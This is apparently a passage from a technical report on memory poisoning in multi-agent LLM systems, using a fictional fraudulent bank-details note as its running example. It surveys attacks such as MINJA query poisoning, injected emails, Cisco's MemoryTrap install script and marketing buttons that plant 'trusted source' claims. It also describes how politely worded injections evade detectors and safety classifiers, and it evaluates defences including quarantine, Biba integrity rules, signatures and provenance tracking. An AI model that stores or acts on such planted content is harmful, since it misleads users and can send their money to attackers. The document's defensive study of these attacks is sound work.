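| A program that the user installs | The program changes the memory files | The program, under the user's rights |
| A stolen credential or an unprotected interface | The attacker writes to the store directly | The attacker |

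Only the last route involves an outsider using a right the company never meant to give, and ordinary write permissions are good at stopping that. On the other routes, the party writing to memory has permission.

### MINJA and the objection that its conditions were too easy

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory using only queries. It assumes that all users share one memory. Each agent stores past queries with its reasoning, and retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples for each new query.

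The MINJA attack is meant to make an agent confuse two things, such as two patients, when a later user asks about one of them. The attacker first asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent reasons accordingly, and the memory stores the result. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the explanation, until the memory contains normal-looking questions about A paired with the agent's own reasoning that leads to B.

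Dong and colleagues attacked agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They used nine pairs of confusable items in each of six configurations. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false reasoning. When other users later asked about the targeted items, the attack succeeded in an average of 76.8% of cases, ranging from 57.0% for patients in one health database to 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o.

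Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that these conditions were idealised. A hospital's memory would already contain many correct records. They repeated a small version of the attack on a health records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six existing entries, two of which were correct records about the targeted patient:

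| Starting memory | Records retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six entries, more attack queries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six entries, more attack queries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Correct entries about the same patient can take up places in the context that poisoned entries would otherwise fill. Retrieving more records weakens this protection because the poisoned entries are then included as well.

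The study is a weak basis for exact figures because it used one pair of patients, one test question and two small models. The attacker sent two to four queries, compared with 15 per pair in most of the original experiments. The memory compared texts by counting the letters that differ, while Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. They had also tested whether harmless queries weaken the attack. When they raised the number of these queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one health database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on the other database and in the shop. But they had chosen harmless queries that did not mention the targeted item, so the two correct records in the later study are a new and more relevant condition.

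*MEMSAD* (2026) also found that a larger memory helps against poisoning. In a store of 1,000 entries, the other records diluted MINJA by a factor of 4.6. AgentPoison, an older attack, still got its entries retrieved every time by using a specially optimised phrase in the query. However, it assumes that the attacker can write to the memory directly, which the company's create rule would prevent.

MINJA's success rate therefore depends on how much the memory already contains about the subject, so 76.8% is not a forecast for a busy store. A long history protects a patient fairly well, but a supplier about whom the company has stored only one note lacks that protection. An employee would ask the research agent to look up a supplier when the company has so little stored about it.

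Torres and colleagues object instead that an attacker would need the user's credentials even to query the agent. This objection is fair for a personal assistant but weaker for the company's support agent, which answers anyone who writes in.

### Agents that store what they read

Two studies from the summer of 2026 examine attackers who cannot talk to the agent and can only place text where the agent will read it. In June, Dash and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, the agent first did a task whose material contained the planted content, and a language model judged whether the content had reached the agent's memory. The agent then received a related request in a new session, and the language model judged whether the stored content affected the agent's behaviour.

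Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first part alone, and report the second part as a share of the successful writes. Multiplying the two gives the share of attacks that worked from beginning to end:

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
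| Instruction that waits for the user's reply | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| Invented record of an earlier success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| Harmful step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 5% | 67% | 43% |

E3 belongs in the row for plausible false facts, where the two agents differ most. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save and loads its memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. A company can therefore lower its risk considerably through software design, though an agent that remembers less is also less useful on long projects.

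These figures come from a study of only one model. For several kinds of task, the agent received the planted text with a label marking it as untrusted instead of finding it with a tool. The study also excluded stores that several users share. It shows that an agent can poison its own future sessions, but it doesn't measure how often one agent's poisoned note misleads another.

In July, Torres and colleagues published tests of an attack they call GhostWriter, which closely resembles the story of E3. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the false address and later uses it when the user wants to write to the colleague, so the message goes to the attacker. They tested 16 such scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each assistant already had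 memories from a simulated working week.

The assistants stored the planted content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The paper does not make clear whether the 60% covers all trials or only those in which the search found the planted entry. The storage rate is a poor measure of the attacker's skill, because most of these designs save nearly everything they receive. The rate of acting on the content is more worrying. It varied with the design and was lowest for ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples rather than as established facts. ExpeL acted on the poison in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

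Both studies also tested prompt-injection detectors and found the same weakness. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injected instructions, was the best of four detectors in the June study. It caught 84% of the content with explicit warning signs, such as commands, but only 43% of the content without them. In the July study, it caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as polite information. An injection filter will therefore miss most notes like E3, because they contain no injected command.

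### Reports from outside the laboratory

Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and later named it MemoryTrap. The attack begins when a user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offers to install the project's packages, and the user agrees. One package contains an installation script that overwrites the agent's memory files for all of the user's projects. The script also changes the user's settings so that the poisoning survives a restart. In Cisco's demonstration, the agent then recommended putting a secret key directly into the program's source code, without any warning.

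The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, the part of the context with the agent's basic instructions. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.1.50, so poisoned memories no longer have the same standing as those instructions. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any scripts that run under the user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

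In MemoryTrap, unlike in E3, the script wrote to the files itself, so nobody had to mislead the model into writing anything. The operating system allowed this because the script had the user's rights. Under a narrower write rule, only a memory service could change the entries, and it would require the agent's own credential. A script running under the user's account would then have to steal that credential before it could overwrite them.

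In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that one poisoned memory can pass to other users and to subagents because systems constantly share context. The mechanism is plausible, but Cisco's published demonstration covers one user's machine, and Cisco mentions effects on teammates only as a possible consequence. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* uses the same disclosure as its main example, and its author, who helps lead OWASP's work on ASI06, took part in the Cisco research, so the three accounts count as one piece of evidence.

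The best evidence that poisoning is used in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with buttons that offer to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The link behind the button fills in a request that also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of examining links in emails, Microsoft found 50 different such requests from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. Ready-made tools for producing these buttons were freely available.

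Microsoft counted poisoning attempts but did not measure how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the claim or whether anyone received a biased recommendation. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The report is good evidence that people outside laboratories have a motive to poison memories and find it easy to try. It doesn't document any financial loss, and the attempts targeted personal assistants, not memories shared by cooperating agents.

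### Append, overwrite and separate areas

The company's policy allows an agent to change only the entries it wrote. Suppose the memory also contains E6, the supplier's real bank details, which an accounts clerk copied from the signed contract. The research agent cannot overwrite E6, but it can append E3. The correct details remain in memory, so if the payments agent searches for the supplier, it should find both entries and notice that they disagree.

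Noticing the disagreement may not be enough. E3 is more recent and claims to announce a change, so an agent that prefers new information would choose the wrong account. An automatic function can even turn appending into overwriting. If the company used a contradiction detector like MemClaw's without restrictions, the research agent could get E6 marked as outdated by writing E3, although it has no right to change E6. The memory should therefore apply the same condition to both operations:

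supersede(a, new, old) is allowed only if change(a, old) is allowed

A company can also give each writer or group of writers a separate area of the memory. The research agent would write to an area for web findings, clerks would maintain the supplier records, and the payments agent would read only the supplier records. This is easy to enforce, since the memory only has to check a list of the areas each agent may use. But the payments agent would also miss useful findings, such as a report that the supplier has gone bankrupt.

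### Quarantine and promotion

Quarantine is less drastic. New entries from agents that read outside material go into a holding area, where other agents cannot retrieve them. Promotion moves an entry into ordinary use after a check. The company could add these rules:

- **Read:** permit only if the entry has been promoted, or the purpose is to review it.
- **Promote:** permit only for an authorised person who did not write the entry or request it.

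The promotion right is valuable to an attacker, so the check has to use something the attacker doesn't control. A clerk who rechecks the web page will find the same false details, so the clerk should telephone the supplier on the number in the signed contract.

People cannot check every note this way, and Torres and colleagues tested a partly automatic gate. In its strictest form, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including possible harm, the source and any conflict with existing memories. Ordinary code combines the scores and rejects memories that score poorly. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. The share of poisoned messages admitted fell to an average of 15% with three of the models as the judge, but was still 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. When another check screened memories at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded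 with the three stronger models, and 20% with Llama. The assistants' answers became only slightly worse.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the gate or adapt to it, so the rate would probably be higher than 12% against attackers who did. Even 12% is far too high for bank details, though it might be acceptable for restaurant recommendations. The company could let an automatic gate promote low-risk notes and require a person to approve anything that contains an account number. In an interview with Help Net Security, Habler recommends quarantine in a second sense, isolating entries quickly once someone discovers they are corrupt. The company needs this as well, because some poison will pass any check.

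### Biba's rule, and why it conflicts with confidentiality

Kenneth Biba, a colleague of Bell and LaPadula at MITRE, proposed a general rule for integrity in the 1970s. It reverses their confidentiality rule. Each process and each object has an integrity level. A process may not read objects below its level, because they could mislead it, and may not write to objects above its level, because it could corrupt them. Write I for the integrity level. A process *p* can then move information from *a* to *b* only if

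I(*a*) ≥ I(*p*) ≥ I(*b*)

Suppose the company uses two levels, unverified < verified. The research agent reads web pages, so it and everything it writes must be unverified. The payments agent is verified, so it cannot read E3, which is unverified, and the fraud fails even if nobody recognises the text as false. When a clerk promotes an entry, a trusted person is raising its level as a deliberate exception to the rule.

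The conflict with confidentiality is easiest to see on E6, the real bank details. E6 is confidential and verified. The research agent has internal clearance and is unverified:

| The research agent wants to | Bell and LaPadula's rule | Biba's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read E6 | Deny, because E6 is above its clearance | Allow, because verified information cannot corrupt the agent |
| Write to E6 | Allow, because information may flow to a higher class | Deny, because the agent could corrupt a verified entry |

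The confidentiality rule alone would let the research agent overwrite the supplier's bank details, though it couldn't see them, and Biba's rule alone would let it read every secret in the company. The company therefore needs both rules, with a separate label for each. If it used one set of levels for both and treated "confidential" as "trusted", an agent could read and write only at its own level, and information would never move between levels.

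Biba's strict rule severely limits agents, which are useful largely because they read things nobody has verified. Biba also described a milder version, in which a process may read anything but drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under this version, the payments agent could read the report of the supplier's bankruptcy but could not write verified entries for the rest of the task. The restriction on entries would not cover the payment itself, which is an action, so the company would need a similar rule for actions.

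### When an authorised writer has been misled

Write rules face a more basic objection, which the story of E3 already suggests. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A write rule decides from the attributes of the agent, the entry, the operation and the circumstances.
2. The research agent must have permission to write notes about suppliers, because this is its job.
3. When a web page misleads the agent, none of these attributes changes. The agent has the same credential and the same recorded purpose, and gives the note the same kind of label.
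4. A rule always gives the same decision for the same attributes.

It follows that a rule which admits the agent's true notes also admits its false ones. For two proposed writes w and w′,

attributes(w) = attributes(w′) ⟹ allow(w) = allow(w′)

If the company gave up the fourth premise, it would lose the predictability that makes rules preferable to a model's judgement. It can partly give up the second premise by narrowing what the research agent may write about.

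The first and third premises are easier to challenge. The memory could compute attributes from the text, such as whether it contains an account number, and block the research agent from writing notes that do. This would stop E3, because account numbers have a recognisable form and the research agent has no need to store them. It would not stop a false claim that a supplier is reliable, because such claims have no recognisable form. The memory could also record as an attribute that the agent had read a web page before writing. That would distinguish the research agent's notes from the clerk's, but not its false notes from its true ones, because it reads web pages for all of them.

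The argument therefore holds for content that looks like what the agent is supposed to write. Dong and colleagues similarly consider permission controls unlikely to stop MINJA, because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else and the stored reasoning fits the task, but they did not test this. GhostWriter supports the argument indirectly. Torres and colleagues assumed that accounts were secure and nobody could tamper with the memory, and the assistants still stored nearly all of the poison. However, these assistants had no rules restricting what they could save. None of these studies ran its attack against a narrow attribute policy, so the argument rests mainly on its logic.

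### Whether narrow write rights limit the damage

A defender of write rules can accept the argument and reply that the rules still limit how far the damage spreads. If the research agent can write only about suppliers, a misleading web page it reads can't corrupt the product notes or the dispute files.

The permissions themselves show how much this is worth. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first may write something that the second may read. Poison that misleads the research agent can reach every agent at the end of a chain of arrows, provided that each agent on the way passes it on. For E3, four policies give these results:

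| Policy | Who can read E3 directly | Can E3 lead to a false payment? |
|---|---|---|
| One common area for all notes | All four agents | Yes |
| An area for supplier notes, open to research and payments | Research, payments | Yes |
| Quarantine until a clerk promotes the note | Research, and the clerk | Only if the clerk approves it |
| Payments reads only records that clerks enter | Research | Only if a clerk copies the false details |

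The second policy halves the number of agents that can read the note but does nothing to prevent the worst outcome, because the payments agent is one of the two that can still read it. Safety therefore depends on whether any chain leads from an agent that reads outside material to one that can do serious harm, more than on the number of agents exposed.

Indirect chains are easy to overlook. Suppose the payments agent may not read the research agent's notes, but the support agent may, and the payments agent uses account summaries that the support agent writes. A summary that mentions the supplier's new bank carries the false details to the payments agent under the support agent's name. Hiding an entry's untrusted origin by transforming it is called laundering. To prevent it, the company has to cut the whole chain or make the summary inherit E3's integrity level.

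The attack studies give the reply some support. MINJA depends on users sharing a memory, so giving each user a separate one would remove its normal route. Dong and colleagues answer that an attacker could still take over a victim's account. That attack is much harder and would poison only one person's memory. With separate memories, though, users could no longer benefit from one another's records.

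Narrow rights are useful even though they cannot detect false notes, and they are most useful between agents that read outside material and agents that can take expensive actions. For supplier payments, the last policy in the table adds little work, because suppliers seldom change banks and a clerk can make a telephone call when one does. The same policy would be much harder to maintain for delivery times or prices, which also come from outside but change every day.

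## What signatures and attribution prove

Once E3 is in the shared memory, the company needs to know who wrote it, whether anybody has changed it since, and what other agents have made from it. The company can rely on the metadata fields for this only if nobody has tampered with them. Cryptography makes the fields hard to forge but doesn't guarantee that their contents are true.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

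A hash function turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A clerk who keeps the hash of E6, the supplier's real bank details, can check later whether the text has changed. The clerk has to keep the hash somewhere safe, because an attacker who can edit both the entry and its hash can replace the hash with one that matches the altered entry.

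A digital signature avoids this weakness by using two keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, and anybody may know the public key. For a message m,

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false

Only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that the matching public key verifies, and changing the signed message makes verification fail. Some systems instead use an HMAC, a tag computed with one secret key. An HMAC is faster, but anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, so it suits a single service that creates and checks all tags.

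Signatures protect entries one at a time. If an attacker deletes E6, every other signature still verifies. A hash chain protects the whole list by including each hash in the next:

h₁ = H(e₁),  hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means concatenation. Altering or removing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who recorded the latest hash can detect the change, but only by recomputing the chain.

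A Merkle log makes it quicker to check a single entry. It combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For the company's first four entries,

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

To prove that E3 is in the log, the memory supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The reader computes h₃ from the entry, combines the three values and compares the result with the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. The reader must get the root from a place that the memory's operator cannot alter. Otherwise, the operator could remove an entry, rebuild the tree and replace the root.

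### Signing and checking an entry

Suppose the research agent has its own key pair. Storing E3 then takes four steps:

1. The memory service assembles the record: identifier, text, writer, time, classification, allowed purposes and sources. The sources include a hash of the web page as the agent fetched it.
2. A program encodes the record as bytes in a fixed way. If it just joined the fields, the identifier "1" with the text "23" would give the same bytes as "12" with "3", and one signature would fit both records.
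3. The program signs the bytes with the research agent's private key.
4. The service stores the record with its signature and adds a hash of it to the Merkle log.

When the payments agent's search finds E3, a program checks it before the text enters the context:

1. It looks up the research agent's public key in a registry that the company maintains. It must not accept a key stored with the entry, because a forger would supply a matching one.
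2. It encodes the record again and verifies the signature. If this fails, it drops the entry and raises an alarm.
3. It checks that the log contains the entry and that no later record withdraws it.
4. It applies the read rule.

The signature has to cover the classification as well as the text. Otherwise an attacker could relabel E1, the dispute note, as public without invalidating the signature.

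### Five cases

| Case | Does the signature check detect it? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits E6 in the database | Yes, at the next read | A backup of the true text, and the log in case the outsider deletes E6 instead |
| The research agent writes an entry in the billing agent's name | Yes, because the billing agent's public key does not fit | A separate key for each agent |
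| Somebody puts an old, validly signed entry back | No | A check that the entry is still current |
| The store merges two entries into one text | It raises a false alarm | A new signature by the merging program, with both originals as sources |
| The research agent signs the false E3 | No | A check against the world, or a limit on what E3 may cause |

For the replay case, suppose a clerk signed an entry saying that transfers up to €10,000 need no second approval, and the company later withdrew it. The old entry still verifies because its bytes haven't changed. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the results to nine models. Two of the systems returned both policies, ranking the revoked one higher in every scenario, and the agents chose the unsafe action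 in more than 40% of trials. The models saw the text of both policies but not the mark that one was invalid. Developers can avoid this fault, since another memory setting in the study withheld records marked as expired.

Memory systems often rewrite their contents, for example by merging texts. After a merge, the original signatures no longer match the new text, even if nobody has attacked anything. A company that gets the resulting false alarms every day will soon ignore them. If the merging program signs the result, the alarms stop, but the signature proves only which program merged the texts, not that it merged them faithfully.

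In the last case, every check succeeds even though the account belongs to a fraudster. The research agent did write E3 on 12 March, after reading that web page, and nobody has altered the note since.

### Who holds the key

The private key must be stored where the model cannot read it, because a prompt injection could make the model reveal a key in its context. Even if the key stays secret, a misleading web page can lead the model to save a false memory with a valid signature. This is possible because the model usually has a function for saving memories, and the program behind that function signs whatever the model passes to it.

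*SMSR* (2026) sends every legitimate write through a trusted server, which tags it with a secret key K:

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

Under standard assumptions about HMAC, an attacker without K cannot forge a tag. But the server cannot determine whether a model requested the write for its task or because of something it read. A second component of the design handles malicious entries that have valid tags. It answers each question several times, each time with a different random sample of the retrieved entries, and returns an answer with the most common verdict. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, has the same limit as the tags. Its records make a malicious write auditable, but they cannot stop a trusted agent from making one after an injection has manipulated it.

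What a signature proves therefore depends on the conditions under which the key signs. The company could let the memory service sign what it observes directly, such as the agent's credential, the time and the recorded task. For bank details, the company could also require a clerk to confirm the account number and then sign on a separate device, since the model can trigger the service's key but not the clerk's.

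*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a signed entry in which the platform's memory service signs, and the record traces the entry to the user's request, the tool call and the permission for the write. Having one service sign everything is simple to run, but an intruder who controls the service can sign for every agent. If each agent has its own key, someone who steals a key can sign only for that agent, but the company has to issue and replace many more keys.

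A thief with a stolen key can also sign entries with a false date, but the Merkle log limits this. If the company gave an auditor a root of the log before the theft, any entry that the root does not cover must have been added later, whatever its date.

### What existing cryptography covers

Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, argue that standard techniques already prevent some of the attacks that machine learning researchers treat as new. They propose hashes and signatures for stored knowledge, hash chains for records of past events, and encryption so that an attacker cannot study the memory before planting something in it. They also propose that agents sign and time-stamp everything they tell each other. If the support agent reports a fact it got from the billing agent, the record should prove that the billing agent supplied it.

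When a third party hosts the memory, a reader can use hashes and signatures to detect a malicious change but not to prevent it. The host could also return an old version with a valid signature. The paper's claim that hashes and signatures would make malicious changes impossible even in this case is therefore too strong.

Their own prototype deals with knowledge bases that the agent does not trust. It uses private information retrieval, which lets an agent fetch an item without revealing which one it wants. Two servers hold the same items v₁, …, vₙ. The agent sends one server a random set S of item numbers, and sends the other the same set with the wanted number i added or removed. Each server combines its items bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation ⊕ and returns the result. Combining the two answers cancels everything except the wanted item:

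(⊕ⱼ∈S vⱼ) ⊕ (⊕ⱼ∈S△{i} vⱼ) = vᵢ

If the two servers do not cooperate, neither can prepare a false answer for a particular question, because each receives only a random set. The method does not protect against a false fact that appears in both copies. The prototype also finds facts and rules by exact name, whereas most agent memories are searched by meaning. Torra and Bras-Amorós report no attack tests. They consider harmful but ordinary-looking conversations between agents the hardest problem, and these tools do not solve it.

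### MemLineage: signatures with a record of derivation

*MemLineage*, a design that Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, pairs each signature with a signed record of where the content came from. Every user, agent and other registered writer has its own key pair for Ed25519, a widely used signature method. Every entry goes into a Merkle log. To delete an entry, the host adds a signed marker with the reason and leaves the original hash in the log, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

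Each entry has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external, such as a web page). Levels 1 and 2 are for entries that a model derived from trusted or untrusted material. When an agent writes an entry c, the system draws a link to it from every entry p that was in the context. The link's weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much p influenced c. The new entry gets the worst level among the parents whose influence exceeds a threshold θ:

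level(c) = max { level(p) : w(p, c) > θ }

Suppose the support agent writes an account summary from the invoice history (level 0, weight 0.8) and E3 (level 3, weight 0.5). With θ = 0.3, the summary gets level 3. By the same rule, an untrusted level persists through any number of summaries as long as every link has a weight above θ. If the support agent signs the account summary, its signature also covers the level, so nobody can improve the level later without invalidating the signature.

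The weak point is how the weights are set. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything in the context, which restricts many harmless entries, as the cautious rule for access labels does. A second language model can estimate the influence more finely. But Ouyang and Hou calculate that if its estimates start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each summary, the fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the untrusted level is lost. By default, an entry with no sufficiently strong link counts as trusted, though a company can reverse this. An attacker may try to cause such gaps on purpose.

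Before a sensitive action such as a transfer, a gate outside the model checks which entries the action's parameters came from. If the account number came from E3, the gate can refuse the transfer, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the number with one from an authorised source such as E6. Agents may still use E3 to answer a harmless question.

#### Tests and costs

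The main test runs three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry without a registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| The agent stores a poisoned experience under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises untrusted text and signs the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

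The runs used no language model, so they all give the same result and the table contains no attack rates. The table confirms that the software follows its design. The middle column is the most useful for a company considering signatures alone, because the last two attacks work the same way as E3.

The tests with real models are small. In one, an agent summarised an untrusted document into memory and recalled the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so in any trial, but the 95% confidence intervals for the attack's success rate extend to 16% and 28%, respectively.

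Ouyang and Hou also placed the gate in six banking cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack succeeded in only one of the six without a defence, so they repeated the test with an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attack then succeeded in all six cases, both without a defence and with signatures alone, but in none with the gate. The agent completed the user's task in two cases when the gate only refused, and in four when the gate could replace the attacker's values. However, the trusted replacement values came from the benchmark's own answers. A real company would need a reliable source for them, which is difficult to establish for supplier accounts.

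Checking individual parameters is less restrictive than blocking every sensitive action after the agent has read anything untrusted. In 13 constructed cases with mixed material, the blanket block let no legitimate actions through, while checking parameters let nine through and still stopped all 13 of the attacker's values.

The cryptography adds little time. Writing an entry took 0.21 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.72, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a typical model call. If a language model estimates the weights, each write needs an extra model call, which these figures exclude. Producing a proof from the Merkle log may become slow as the log grows, since it took 0.016 milliseconds with 16 entries and 0.30 with 256. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the tree's greater depth, but the depth only doubles while the time rises eighteenfold,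 so the prototype probably recomputes much of the tree for each proof. At that rate, a log of 10,000 entries would need about 12 milliseconds per proof.

### Three meanings of attribution

After the payments agent has sent money to the fraudster, "where did this come from?" can mean three things:

| Question | Evidence | Answer for the false payment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the entry? | The signature | The research agent |
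| What was it derived from? | The recorded sources | A web page, fetched on 12 March |
| What caused the harm? | A repeat of the task without the suspected entry | E3, if the payment then goes to the right account |

A company that traces the note only to its writer may replace the research agent, although any agent that read the page might have written the same note. The sources identify the page, but not what caused the payment. The payments agent may have had E3, E6 and ten other entries in its context, and the derivation record lists all of them. Even a complete chain, like the 50 that Margalit and colleagues reconstructed, shows only which entries an agent could have used, so finding the cause takes an experiment.

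### The Misattribution Gap

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a store does not record where its documents came from. They use the term Misattribution Gap for cases where investigators blame the model for harm that came from the memory. They built a pipeline of three agents that retrieve company policies, summarise them and write a report. They put 90 genuine background documents and one false policy into the pipeline's shared store. The false policy told agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. They repeated this with 70 false policies from finance and health care.

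The false policies contained no obvious attack, so the safety classifiers had little to detect. The abstract reports that four classifiers detected nothing, but the detailed results support this for only two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, while WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents on upload. The official wording seems to have helped the policies avoid detection. When Ahad and colleagues rewrote five of them as blunt commands, WildGuard caught four, and AprielGuard and Granite Guardian caught one each.

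The amount of harm the documents did depends on how it is measured. A text search found prohibited identifiers in 19% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found violations in 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without containing the searched words. Some of these outputs probably would not count as leaks in a real company.

The headline result concerns 64 failures that the planted documents had caused. Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure:

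| Method | Verdicts on the 64 failures |
|---|---|
| Compares causes with the whole log | 32 memory, 32 model |
| Reasons from the log about what would have happened otherwise | 64 model |
| Examines the agent's reasoning | 64 ambiguous |

The claim that all 64 were blamed on the model is true of only one of the three methods. None of them reliably found the real cause, and a company that followed the second method would retrain its model and leave the false policy in the store.

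Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a faulty model. They assume that the auditor learns nothing useful from the retrieved text, though the logs contain it. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the false policy as its authority in its reasoning, which would give a human investigator an obvious lead. An auditor can also run the same model with a clean memory and see whether the violations stop.

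One of the three remedies from Ahad and colleagues applies this idea by removing one entry at a time, starting with those agents retrieve most often, and repeating the task several times after each removal. If the harm stops, the removed entry was the cause. The method found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team revised the experiment over six rounds until it met all their criteria, and two of the earlier rounds had a false alarm.

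Removing one entry at a time also fails when either of two entries is enough to cause the harm. If an account summary repeats the fraudster's account number, removing E3 alone doesn't change the outcome, so the method would wrongly rule out E3 as a cause. The company should therefore remove E3 together with everything derived from it, and run the test with simulated payments.

Another remedy is to mark a document as external when somebody uploads it and keep the mark in the store. At retrieval, a program removes instructions about data fields from marked documents. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. Fides, whose labels last no longer than a session, lost them in 101 cases, and the attack succeeded in every one. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reword the instructions to avoid the filter, and that a summary can hide the external origin.

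They also propose watching for documents that turn up in the searches of several agents with different tasks. In their tests, this perfectly separated the planted policies from the genuine ones, but an attacker could evade it by planting several documents, each aimed at one agent.

### Finding and withdrawing what came from a bad source

Once a clerk has established that E3 is false, deleting it is the easy part. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the identified poison from the store restored clean answers in more than 90% of the affected cases at three levels of difficulty. But *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, indexes and copies can bring the contamination back after an apparent clean-up. The record of derivation shows where to look. For a bad entry b, the entries to examine are

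D(b) = { e : a chain of derivation links leads from b to e }

Suppose three later entries are in this set:

| Entry | Made from | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E7, an account summary | E3 and the invoice history | Withdraw it and write it again from the invoice history |
| E8, a payment plan for April | E7 | Withdraw it and write it again from the new summary |
| E9, a note that the supplier delivers late | The delivery log, with E3 also in the context | Keep it if the delivery log supports the whole note |

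The company should also follow the links backwards from E3 to the web page, then look for other entries from that page or site. The *memorywire* experiments suggest that this works much better than looking for suspicious text. *memorywire* planted 30 false entries in a store and compared seven clean-up procedures, using a score that combined removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison's return. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that examined the text scored 0.036. Even the best procedure missed one of the five kinds of poison, the kind *memorywire* calls entangled.

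Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, automated the more selective approach. Their program starts from an already diagnosed fault, traces what depends on it, and keeps anything with independent support. It then repeats only the steps needed for the corrected answer. It answered correctly in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases, compared with 77.3% for a language model that judged what to repair. It also kept all harmless memories and made 41.8% fewer model calls. However, in 26.6% of cases the failure returned when the repaired memory was used again, compared with 12.1% for the language model, which repeated more of the work.

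For bank details, the lower rate of recurrence would be worth the extra calls. The program's test for independent support is also lenient, since it keeps a step if one unaffected source supports even part of the content. If E9 recorded that the supplier delivers late and has changed banks, the program could keep the whole note because the delivery log supports the part about late deliveries. A clerk should check any entry that mentions an account.

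All of this requires complete records from before the attack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of them. It also notes that a log nobody can alter helps investigations but can make deletion impossible, and that merging entries can destroy the links needed for thorough deletion. A Merkle log that holds only hashes eases the conflict with deletion, because the company can erase E3's text while keeping proof that the entry existed. To preserve the links, the memory must record the sources every time it merges entries.

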